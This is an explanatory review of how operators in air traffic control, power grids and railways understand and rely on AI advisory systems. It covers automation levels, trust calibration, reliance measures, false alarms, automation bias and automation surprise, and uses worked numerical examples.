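# How Operators Understand and Rely on AI Advisers in Critical Infrastructure

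## What an advisory system is and what its operator does

An advisory system, or adviser, is a computer system that recommends an action or raises a warning but cannot carry out the action itself. Air traffic controllers work with these systems every day, and the companies that run power grids and railways are introducing more of them. The operator is the person who receives the advice, decides what to do, and is responsible for the result. An advisory is a single recommendation, such as "turn flight A ten degrees left".

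Nothing happens until the operator acts, so an adviser's value depends only partly on its accuracy. It also depends on whether the operator follows the adviser when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Whether operators do this is a question for human factors research, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines.

### The four stages of automation

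*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. An adviser fits this definition even though it does not move aircraft or switch power lines, because it takes over work that operators once did in their heads.

Advisory systems vary in how much of the operator's work they take over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to describe this variation. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. An advisory system does most or all of the first two, may do part of the third, and leaves the fourth to a person.

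The field still divides the third stage into steps using an older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank. At successive lower levels, the computer lists the possible actions, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At the next level up, it executes its suggestion as soon as the human approves, and is no longer an adviser. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a planned system for dividing airspace into sectors. It could work as an adviser, recommending a layout to the supervisor, or under "management by consent", putting the layout into effect once the supervisor agrees.

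The scale is useful for sorting systems, but it is doubtful that it predicts how well people will work with them. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in process control, and they write that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance there.

Air traffic control offers the clearest examples. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft, and several tools warn of one. The short-term conflict alert looks one to two minutes ahead and serves as a last safety net, according to *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety (pilots have a separate collision-avoidance system in the cockpit). Medium-term conflict detection looks up to twenty minutes ahead, as SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) explains. Both tools stop at the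 second stage, so they warn the controller of a conflict but leave the controller to resolve it. The tactical controller tool looks up to five to eight minutes ahead and goes slightly beyond the second stage. The controller normally activates it to check a particular pair of aircraft, and SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* notes that it may also suggest a new heading for one or both. A conflict resolution advisory covers the third stage in full because it names the manoeuvre.

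Power grid engineers have had less help of this kind. Congestion occurs when flows exceed what the lines can safely carry now or could carry after the loss of one element. To relieve it, an engineer can change how the grid is connected, shift generation between plants, limit consumption or draw on batteries. Mussi and colleagues report that engineers mostly search these options by hand and test them in simulation. The industry envisions an assistant that would recommend the action. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists two other designs. One is an agent that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so the alert concerns the software's limits as much as the state of the grid. The other is GridOptions, which the paper calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a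 transmission operator's control room.

A railway dispatcher dealing with a late train can change its speed, path or platform, and each change affects other trains. The Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways monitors traffic in real time and provides routing options. Railway operators are also exploring systems that detect a problem, decide on a new plan and execute it, while a supervisor only adjusts parameters. These systems are no longer advisers, because they cover all four stages.

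### One advisory, from conflict to instruction

An invented case illustrates the stages. Flight A is heading east and flight B north, both at 35,000 feet and 450 knots (nautical miles per hour). A is 60 nautical miles short of the point where their paths cross, and B is 63 short of it. The controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

Radar and the aircraft's position broadcasts supply the data for the first stage. In the second, the adviser projects both flights forward. If r is the position of B relative to A and v is its relative velocity, the two aircraft are closest after a time t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the distance between them is then |r + vt|. In this example, t is 8.2 minutes and the distance is 2.1 nautical miles, which is a conflict. Tools in service use more detailed data. AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution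 tool* (2007) describes one that computes trajectories from flight plans, aircraft performance and weather, refines them as it tracks the actual flight, and puts a buffer zone around each.

In the third stage, the adviser tests manoeuvres. It calculates that a ten-degree left turn by flight A would raise the closest distance to 9.7 nautical miles, and displays the advisory on the screen.

The controller now has to judge whether the new heading would take A towards a third aircraft, a storm or a colleague's sector. Many centres provide a what-if probe, a tool that shows the consequences of a clearance before the controller issues it. At the British control centre in Swanwick, the iFACTS system has let controllers check changes of flight level this way since 2011. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* notes that the screen can become too cluttered to read when both the old and the new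 trajectory contain several conflicts, and that some versions handle only vertical clearances. With those versions, the controller would have to judge this turn by eye.

The fourth stage takes place over the radio. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on a test environment for conflict detection, describes how controllers combine surveillance data with standardised voice communication to form and issue instructions. The controller tells flight A to turn left onto heading 080, the pilot reads the instruction back, and the aircraft turns.

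Instead of accepting the advisory, the controller could have modified it, for instance by turning A fifteen degrees to leave more room. The controller could also have considered it and rejected it in favor of something else, such as a climb for B. A controller who is in a hurry, or who has seen poor advisories before, might ignore it without evaluating it. The controller could also have asked for the reason behind the advisory, which would have delayed the decision.

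Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) to imagine most of these situations. The situations included agreeing with an advisory because it matched their own assessment, adjusting it slightly to suit the traffic flow, thinking a simpler turn would do, and receiving different advice for two similar conflicts.

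Some of these responses look the same from the outside. Two controllers may issue the same turn, one after working it out independently and the other after reading it off the screen. If a controller issues no instruction, a log of clearances will not show whether they rejected the advice or overlooked it.

### A veto, and less practice in using it

Leaving the action to a person allows them to check the advice, if there is time. Mussi and colleagues describe the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. On the grid, the deadline may be the moment an overloaded line gets so hot that it disconnects automatically. For flight A, the ten-degree turn preserves 5 nautical miles of separation only if it begins within about five minutes of the advisory. If the radio exchange takes half a minute, the controller has about four and a half minutes to look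 for a reason to refuse. Doing nothing until then is in effect a decision against the turn, because the advice is no longer valid and a sharper turn or a change of level has to replace it.

The veto matters because a controller may have information that the adviser lacks, such as a pilot's report of a sick passenger. But it comes with liability. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that human operators, from flight planners to controllers, bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety in air traffic. They remain responsible even when software proposes the manoeuvre, and they may not know how the software arrived at it. Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how much oversight a person can exercise in that position.

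*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the operator's position tends to get worse with time. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants in which a computer controls the process and a human takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that people retrieve knowledge well if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and seeing whether it worked. An operator who stops controlling the plant therefore loses the ability to control it, but will need that ability in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. The problem is hidden in the first generation after automation because those operators used to do the job by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.

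Bainbridge argues that an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and in a less integrated way than one who generates the sequence of actions themselves, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She adds that if the operator merely passes on the computer's instruction, the computer might as well activate a device that is more reliable than the operator.

Bainbridge argues that checking the computer's decisions is an impossible task for the operator. Engineers install the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more precise criteria. For the same reason, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with, it is unclear how reliable the operator's verdict is.

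The argument applies only partly to advisers. A controller with a conflict resolution tool still watches the traffic, speaks to the pilots and sees what each turn does, so much of the skill stays in use. But the controller doesn't practise finding solutions, and needs that ability to notice when a proposed one is poor. Bainbridge's paper is also short and conceptual, with no data of its own. It cites one study, which she knew from a conference talk, in which a computer aid made performance worse, but through extra work rather than loss of skill. The operators still reached their own decisions and had to check the computer as well.

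She proposes regular periods of manual control or, failing that, simulator practice. She also concludes that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make those decisions by methods and criteria, and at a pace, that those people can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement.

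### Situation awareness and the mental model

To follow a decision in this way, an operator needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. The controller in the example sees two aircraft at the same altitude, understands that their paths cross, and predicts that they will reach the crossing at nearly the same time.

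The second is a mental model, the operator's working idea of how the adviser behaves, which the operator uses to predict its output and errors. Mussi and colleagues include the system's capabilities and limitations in this model. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name three other models that operators hold: one of the network they run, one of their own strengths and weaknesses, and one of how their decisions affect the people they work with.

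Situation awareness goes out of date within minutes, but a mental model can last for years, even if it is false. A controller may understand the traffic perfectly and still wrongly believe that the adviser accounts for closed military airspace. That controller will accept a turn into a closed area without checking it, or will at least check for the wrong things.

Tools can improve the first kind of knowledge. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, tested a set of detection and what-if tools in simulations and in a trial alongside live traffic. SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* reports better situation awareness among controllers. The programme is describing its own work, and controllers who understand the traffic better may not know any more about where the tools fail.

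### Transparency and explanation

Designers can supply what the operator lacks through transparency or explanation, which people often confuse. Transparency means showing what the system is doing, which inputs it is using and what its limits are. An explanation answers the operator's particular question about why the system gave this advice and not another. For flight A, a transparent display would show the predicted distance of 2.1 nautical miles, the age of the wind data and that the adviser disregards military airspace. If the controller asked why A should turn and not B, the explanation would be that a turn by B would bring it too close to a third flight.

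Transparency and explanation can exist without each other. Fennedy and colleagues imagine a conflict detection tool that reveals its entire neural network, a kind of program that learns its behaviour from examples. The tool is transparent, but it explains nothing because the algorithm is too complex for any controller to understand. Their second example is a tool whose manufacturer keeps the logic secret, but which displays "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes". This message gives the controller a usable reason without showing how the tool found it.

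In their example, transparency concerns a system's internals. Endsley uses the word more broadly in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, the abstract of a talk. There, transparency concerns the present and the near future and supports situation awareness, while explanation mostly looks back and builds the mental model. The difference matters in practice because a published algorithm may satisfy an auditor but not help a controller with four minutes left, who needs the current inputs and limits on the screen. Fennedy and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explainability for end users from explainability for system designers and auditors.

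### Four kinds of adviser

What an operator could know, given unlimited patience and an open manual, depends on how engineers built the adviser.

An operator could know everything that matters about an advisory system with fixed rules. The short-term conflict alert, in its basic form, assumes that an aircraft will keep to its present track. A controller who knows this can predict that the tool may warn about a flight that is about to turn away from danger, or fail to warn about one that is about to turn into it. Some versions also use data entered by the pilot or controller, so the controller has to know which version is running.

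An adviser that works by optimisation searches many possible plans for the one with the best score. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, traditional railway traffic management relies heavily on such methods. The dispatcher may know the scoring formula and the constraints, but cannot retrace the search. Suppose a junction can take one train at a time, and each minute of delay adds 2 points for an express and 1 for a freight train, with the lower score being better. Holding the express for 3 minutes scores 6 and holding the freight train for 5 minutes scores 5, so the adviser recommends holding the freight train. If a new forecast raises the freight train's delay to 7 minutes, the adviser recommends holding the express instead. A dispatcher who knows the weights can understand the change, and can compare the two scores to see exactly why the adviser didn't choose the other train. With fifty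 trains that explanation still exists, but nobody could work it out by hand before the first train reached the junction.

When an adviser uses machine learning, the formula for choosing an action is no longer visible. Engineers give the system examples, or let it learn by trial and error in a simulator, and its behaviour ends up depending on a great many numerical settings. According to slides that the National Academies (2019) presented to human factors specialists, such systems have no rules to hand over, although researchers can sometimes extract some, and developers may update the systems monthly, weekly or even daily, so one round of operator training will not last. An operator could instead know the range of situations in the training data, the inputs and the record of past errors. This knowledge matters because a system can fail unexpectedly at the limits of the conditions for which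 engineers designed it, which the National Academies' report calls brittleness. Mussi and colleagues suggest building human-written safety constraints into the learned model. An operator would then know some actions that the adviser will never propose, even without knowing how it chooses among the rest.

Advisers that use language models, the technology behind chatbots, have also reached industrial control rooms. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* describes a product that combines AI and language models to analyse plant data and offer guidance. In a pilot with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead. That figure is hard to judge because the announcement gives no rate of false warnings.

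A language model's internal workings are as opaque as those of other learned systems, though it looks like the easiest of the four kinds to understand because it can give reasons for its advice in fluent sentences. It generates those reasons in the same way as it generates the advice. An operator can check any readings cited in a reason against the plant's own instruments, but this shows only whether the readings are correct, not whether the advice was based on them.

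## When to rely on advice and how reliance is measured

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice. A controller relies on the adviser when they turn flight A onto the heading it proposed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

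Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape a person's trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A dispatcher who trusts a routing tool may have no time to open it, while one who distrusts it may still accept its plan because six trains are late and there is no other plan.

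Questionnaires about trust are a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a trust scale with how often they followed an AI system's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Lee and See cite an older experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation were better at detecting its failures. They detected 53.4% of them, against 18.7% for the comparison group. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

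### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

A controller might trust a conflict resolution tool based on its performance, because the last two hundred turns it suggested were sound. The trust is also based on process if the controller knows that the tool projects each flight along its filed route, and that this works well for aircraft in cruise. It is also based on purpose if the controller knows that the designers built the tool for cruising traffic, not for aircraft descending to an airport.

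People infer one basis for trust from another, so a controller who has only seen good results may assume that the method behind them is sound. Lee and See argue that trust is volatile when it depends on a single basis and more stable when it depends on several. This is a problem for advisers that use machine learning. Their process is hard to see, so operators have to judge them mostly by performance, and a few bad advisories can undo that trust even if they all came from one unusual situation.

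A person's trust in a system also has to match the system's capability, a match Lee and See call calibration. But a controller can be well calibrated on average and still trust a tool equally in clear weather and in thunderstorms, when it performs much worse. Such trust is low in resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and in specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

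### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two kinds of failure that occur when trust in automation doesn't match its capability. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

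Both examples involve automation that acts by itself. With an adviser, misuse means accepting a bad recommendation, such as a turn into closed military airspace. Disuse might mean ignoring a conflict warning because the last ten were false.

One operator can show both misuse and disuse on the same shift. A manager who responds to an accident by telling staff to trust the adviser less may reduce misuse and increase disuse by the same amount. The amount of trust is the wrong thing to adjust, as the following example shows.

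### Knowing where the adviser fails

A hypothetical operator chooses between two actions in each case and is right 80% of the time in any weather. An AI adviser is right in 97.5% of ordinary cases but 60% of storm cases, which make up 20% of the total.

Out of 1,000 cases, 800 are ordinary and 200 involve storms. An operator who always follows the adviser gets 780 ordinary cases and 120 storm cases right, or 90% overall. An operator who follows it except in storms gets the same 780 ordinary cases and 160 storm cases (80%) right, or 94% overall.

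A third operator has heard that the adviser is sometimes wrong and overrides a random fifth of its advice. In 1,000 cases, the operator follows the adviser in 800, with 90% accuracy, and uses their own judgment in 200, with 80% accuracy. That gives 720 plus 160 correct decisions, or 88%, compared with 90% for following every advisory.

The operator who overrides in storms and the one who overrides at random both reject 200 of 1,000 advisories. The six-point difference between them comes entirely from the first operator knowing where the adviser fails. The two might still get identical scores on a trust questionnaire.

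Under the better strategy, the operator follows the adviser wherever it is more accurate than the operator would be alone. This comparison has to be made separately for each kind of situation. If storms also reduced the operator's own accuracy to 50%, overriding the adviser in storms would do harm, even though the adviser is least accurate then. For the same reason, there is no general level of reliability above which an adviser is worth following. A 2007 study put that level at about 70%, but other studies found that less reliable aids could still help people who had access to the raw data.

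### Two ratios

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and overriding it when it is worse. Researchers usually apply a stricter test. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) write that to complement an AI system, a person must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct, and that people are often unable to do this.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure it. Participants first answer alone, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness count. They yield two ratios:

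- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all those in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of all those in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

The storm example provides the numbers for both, if the operator's errors are unrelated to the adviser's. The last three columns of the table show how many cases end in the right decision under each strategy, including never reading the advice.

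| First answer | Advice | Cases | Overrides in storms | Overrides a random fifth | Never reads the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 156 | 144 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 940 | 880 | 800 |

The operator who overrides in storms has a relative AI reliance of 87% (156/180) and a relative self-reliance of 80% (64/80). The operator who overrides at random scores 80% (144/180) and 20% (16/80). An operator who always follows the advice would score 100% and 0%, and one who never reads it would score 0% and 100%. The two ratios distinguish between two operators who reject the same number of advisories.

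The ratios can underrate a sensible operator. For the operator who overrides in storms, they count 24 cases as failures to rely on good advice because the adviser happened to be right and the operator was wrong. Given the adviser's record in storms, though, overriding was the better choice each time. An investigator who looks at one bad outcome could likewise fault an operator for a sensible decision.

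*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best result anyone could get by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's. In this example, an operator who cannot tell whether there is a storm can reach at most 90%, by always following the AI. An operator who knows the weather can reach 94%. A perfect score on both ratios would require 98%, which the operator could reach only by recognising individual errors from some sign other than the weather.

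The ratios also leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice are both wrong. In these cases, agreement may make an operator more confident and less likely to check again. The table also has no natural place for a controller who is advised to issue a ten-degree turn and issues a fifteen-degree turn instead. And the ratios count every error equally, although a missed conflict can kill people and an unnecessary detour wastes fuel.

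### Reliance without a first answer

In live operations, nobody records a first answer. The controller sees the advisory and the traffic at the same time, and the log contains only the advice and the clearance. The table therefore loses its first column, and rows that differ only in that column can no longer be told apart.

The operator who never reads the advice does not rely on the adviser at all, but appears in the log to accept 80% of good advice and reject 80% of bad advice. The adviser is right in 900 cases, and this operator's decision matches the advice in 720 of them. The adviser is wrong in 100 cases, and the operator decides differently in 80. By the share of bad advice rejected, this operator does better than the one who overrides in storms, who rejects 64%.

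*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), which analyses students' conversations with ChatGPT, explains that people are asked for a first answer before they see the advice to distinguish those who recognised good advice from those who already had the same idea.

Live operations also often lack a record of the right answer. If a controller turns flight A and nothing happens, the turn may have been necessary, or the aircraft might have passed safely without it. Several different turns may have been acceptable.

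Experimenters can avoid both problems because they choose the cases and know the answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty asked participants for a first answer before showing the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, though some of these were part of larger projects that used both methods. Showing the advice from the start allows fewer measures because researchers can't observe whether participants change their minds.

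But asking for a first answer changes the task, because the person has to work through the problem before seeing the advice. An operator with many aircraft to handle may not do that. For flight A, working through the problem first would also use up part of the four and a half minutes the controller has for checking. Such an experiment may therefore overestimate how well people judge advice at work.

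Raees and Papangelis also found little agreement on what to measure. Ten of the studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used an older one that only compares the advice with the final decision. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which can be high either because the person judged the advice well or because the adviser was usually right. In the storm example, someone who follows the advice blindly is right 90% of the time.

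The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers separated the trials by whether the AI was right, they found no evidence that participants were better at telling good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If most advice is correct, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the overall rate.

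Operators of critical infrastructure are almost absent from this research. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About a third of the studies simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Crowd workers use a system for perhaps an hour and have little to lose, whereas a controller may use the same tool for years. The ratios are also useful for studying professionals, but the values measured in crowd workers may not apply to them.

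### False alarms and misses

*Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems*, by Zhong, Goh and Woo, defines a false alarm as a warning in a situation that does not call for one, and a miss as the absence of a warning in a real emergency. False alarms make people rely less on the warnings, while misses make them less willing to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A controller who has seen many false alarms responds to the next warning slowly or not at all, which is dangerous when the warning is genuine. Zhong and colleagues call this the "cry wolf effect". A controller who knows that the tool sometimes misses problems can no longer assume that all is well when it gives no warning. The safe response is to keep checking the traffic by eye, but then the tool saves much less labour than it was supposed to.

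Conflicts are rare, so even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are heading for a conflict. It detects 9 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, or about 100. Only 9 of its 109 warnings are genuine, about one in twelve. Engineers could make the tool sensitive enough to catch all 10 conflicts. If this doubled the false alarms to 200, only one warning in 21 would be genuine, and controllers would have even more reason to ignore the warnings.

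In this example, the controller sees many false alarms for every miss. Only one of the 9,891 pairs without a warning is a conflict, so a controller who stopped checking those pairs would almost always do so without consequence. Zhong and colleagues report that operators look at the raw information less often when they have automation, and less still when it is more reliable. Improving a tool can therefore make its remaining misses more dangerous, because operators are less likely to be checking when they happen.

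### Why rare errors are hard to learn from

An operator needs to see many cases to learn how often an adviser fails. Even 300 advisories in a row without an error don't rule out an error rate of 1%, because an adviser with that rate still has a 5% chance of producing such a run. Learning where the failures occur takes even longer. The pattern in the storm example is easy to notice because storms are common and the adviser fails in 40% of them. If the failures instead occurred in a runway configuration that the airport uses twice a year, a controller might not notice the pattern in an entire career.

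The operator also has to recognise an error. If the controller follows a safe but poor advisory, such as a turn longer than necessary, nothing on the screen shows the error. If the controller rejects an advisory, nobody finds out what would have happened. Errors that cause visible trouble are the easiest to learn from, but they are also the rarest in a well-run control room.

People respond out of proportion to this limited evidence. Studies have found that trust drops after the first failure and recovers slowly, although one failure in several hundred cases is weak evidence of the overall error rate. After long periods without a failure, people become too trusting, which psychologists call learned carelessness. In experiments, people monitored automation much better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant, but this does not justify making a working adviser less dependable.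 Learning an adviser's weak spots without waiting for accidents depends on operators' training and their mental model of the adviser.

### Automation bias in trained professionals

One might expect years of training to protect operators from bad advice. Experiments with pilots and controllers suggest that it does so only partly.

Researchers use the term automation bias for both errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine to idle in response to such an alert. Their account of their own reliance was wrong, which is another reason to measure behaviour.

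Pilots also make errors of omission. In a 2001 study, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when they used a system that displays engine faults and alerts the crew than when they monitored the engines themselves. Another study found that a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to automation bias. Experience seems to help somewhat. Pilots with about 440 flight hours caught more automation failures than people who were not pilots, but both groups became complacent.

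It is hard to say how common these errors are. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission than of omission, while a third found omissions in 55% of cases and no errors of commission. The rates depend on the task, the other information available and how plausible the wrong advice is, so they give little indication of how often a grid engineer would accept a bad recommendation.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) provide the evidence closest to an advisory system in air traffic control. Experienced controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts several minutes ahead. When the aid failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without the aid. Yet Zhong and colleagues report that the controllers' ratings of trust in the aid were not high even when it was 100% reliable. People may come to depend on a tool because it saves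 effort, whether or not they say they trust it.

### When automation selects the action

The aid in that experiment detected conflicts and left controllers to resolve them. An adviser that recommends a solution takes over more of the work, and there is evidence that its failure does more harm.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (average tau of 0.51 across 16 studies), but worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine studies). Situation awareness also fell slightly with more automation (average tau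 of −0.29).

The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It was much stronger in six studies that compared automation for analysing information with automation for selecting an action, where tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Their explanation, which resembles Bainbridge's, is that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation.

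The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, worked on both. A breakdown also differs from bad advice. Operators can see that an adviser has gone blank, but a wrong advisory may look like any other. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness, not as poor performance after a breakdown.

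Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results may not apply to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four used military staff on a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's has a result for performance after a breakdown, and the meta-analysis scores it as zero. That score seems inconsistent with the controllers' poorer detection when the aid failed. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation.

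In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator, varying how much a computerised procedure system helped them carry out procedures. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and had better situation awareness.

In a reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the plant failed in this experiment, not the procedure system. A valve did not close, and the crews dealt with it using an aid that still worked. An aid for handling faults should help with a fault, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the aid itself fails. They add that eight crews in each condition may be too few to detect a difference. The experiment measured situation awareness by asking which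 plant readings were important, not what those readings were at the time. The crews did rate themselves as less involved with more automation, as expected.

The objection about the valve is the strongest for anyone choosing an adviser, because the danger is bad advice. But it does not make up for the meta-analysis having almost no data from professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. They describe a test in which the procedure system would become unavailable, or suggest a wrong step, while a licensed crew is using it.

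## How an adviser that takes no action can surprise its operator

An automation surprise is a mismatch between what an operator expected of a system and what the system did or showed. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits, where the system that surprised the pilots was also flying the aircraft. An adviser takes no action, but it can still surprise an operator by showing an unexpected warning or failing to show an expected one. Air traffic controllers seem to have such surprises far more often than pilots do.

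### From the cockpit to the control room

In the 1980s, airlines introduced aircraft whose computers could follow a planned route, hold a speed and level off at a chosen altitude. Earl Wiener studied the pilots of these aircraft for NASA, and his 1989 report is usually cited for three questions they asked about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

In 1995, Everett Palmer defined an automation surprise as automation behaving differently from what the operator expects. Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues (2024) still use this definition in *Safety Assessment 2030*, from their work for LFV, the Swedish air navigation service. Palmer's paper covered two cockpit cases, and its title begins "Oops, it didn't arm". Pilots arm a function when they set it to engage later, for example to level the aircraft off at a certain altitude.

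Many early cases involved mode confusion, which occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode a system is in. A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed while landing at San Francisco in July 2013. Its autothrottle was designed to adjust engine power to hold a chosen speed, but an unintended mode change had stopped it from doing so, and the crew did not realise this. According to the accident investigators, the crew were busy correcting a poorly managed descent, so the monitoring pilot was less aware of what the other pilot was doing when the mode changed.

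Sarter, Woods and Billings argued in 1997 that surprises like this come from a failure to design people and machines as one coordinated team, not simply from too much automation or human error. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) lists three conditions that this line of research found behind such surprises. The system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

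All three conditions can apply to an adviser. It recalculates its predictions and changes the screen without being asked, even though it cannot turn an aircraft. Its operator may not know which inputs it uses. The operator also cannot tell from a conflict warning whether it will still be on the screen in a minute.

### From expectation to conclusion

Surprise depends on what a person already expects. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, interviewed 20 pilots about surprising situations and collected 48 cases. They use "frame" to mean the set of ideas that connects a person's observations and guides what they look for next. When an observation doesn't fit the frame, the person has to extend the frame or replace it.

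Suppose a controller clears flight A to climb to 37,000 feet to resolve its conflict with flight B. The controller expects the conflict warning to disappear, but it stays on the screen. They may not notice it at first if they are looking at another part of the sector. If they do notice it, they have to work out why it is still there. Perhaps they forgot to enter the new level, so the tool still projects A at 35,000 feet. Perhaps the tool assumes a slower climb than A is making. Or the warning may now concern another aircraft at 37,000 feet that the controller has overlooked.

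A controller who forgot to enter the level can recover in seconds by entering it. But one who has seen many false alarms may blame the tool's assumption about the climb, because that explanation is plausible and requires no action. If there really is another aircraft at 37,000 feet, the controller has wrongly dismissed a warning that could have corrected their picture of the traffic, and now thinks less of the tool.

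According to Meyer and colleagues, a mismatch exists as soon as the system's behavior differs from what the operator expects, but a surprise happens only when the operator notices. A colleague or an investigator may discover the mismatch instead, or it may go undiscovered. A surprise is therefore partly good news, because it gives the operator a chance to correct a false belief. In their model, it is one of the barriers that stop an error from turning into an accident.

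Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a physiological reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud noise can startle even someone who expects it. An event that unfolds slowly can surprise someone without startling them, and most surprises from advisers are probably of this kind. Slow surprises are easier to handle but also easier to miss.

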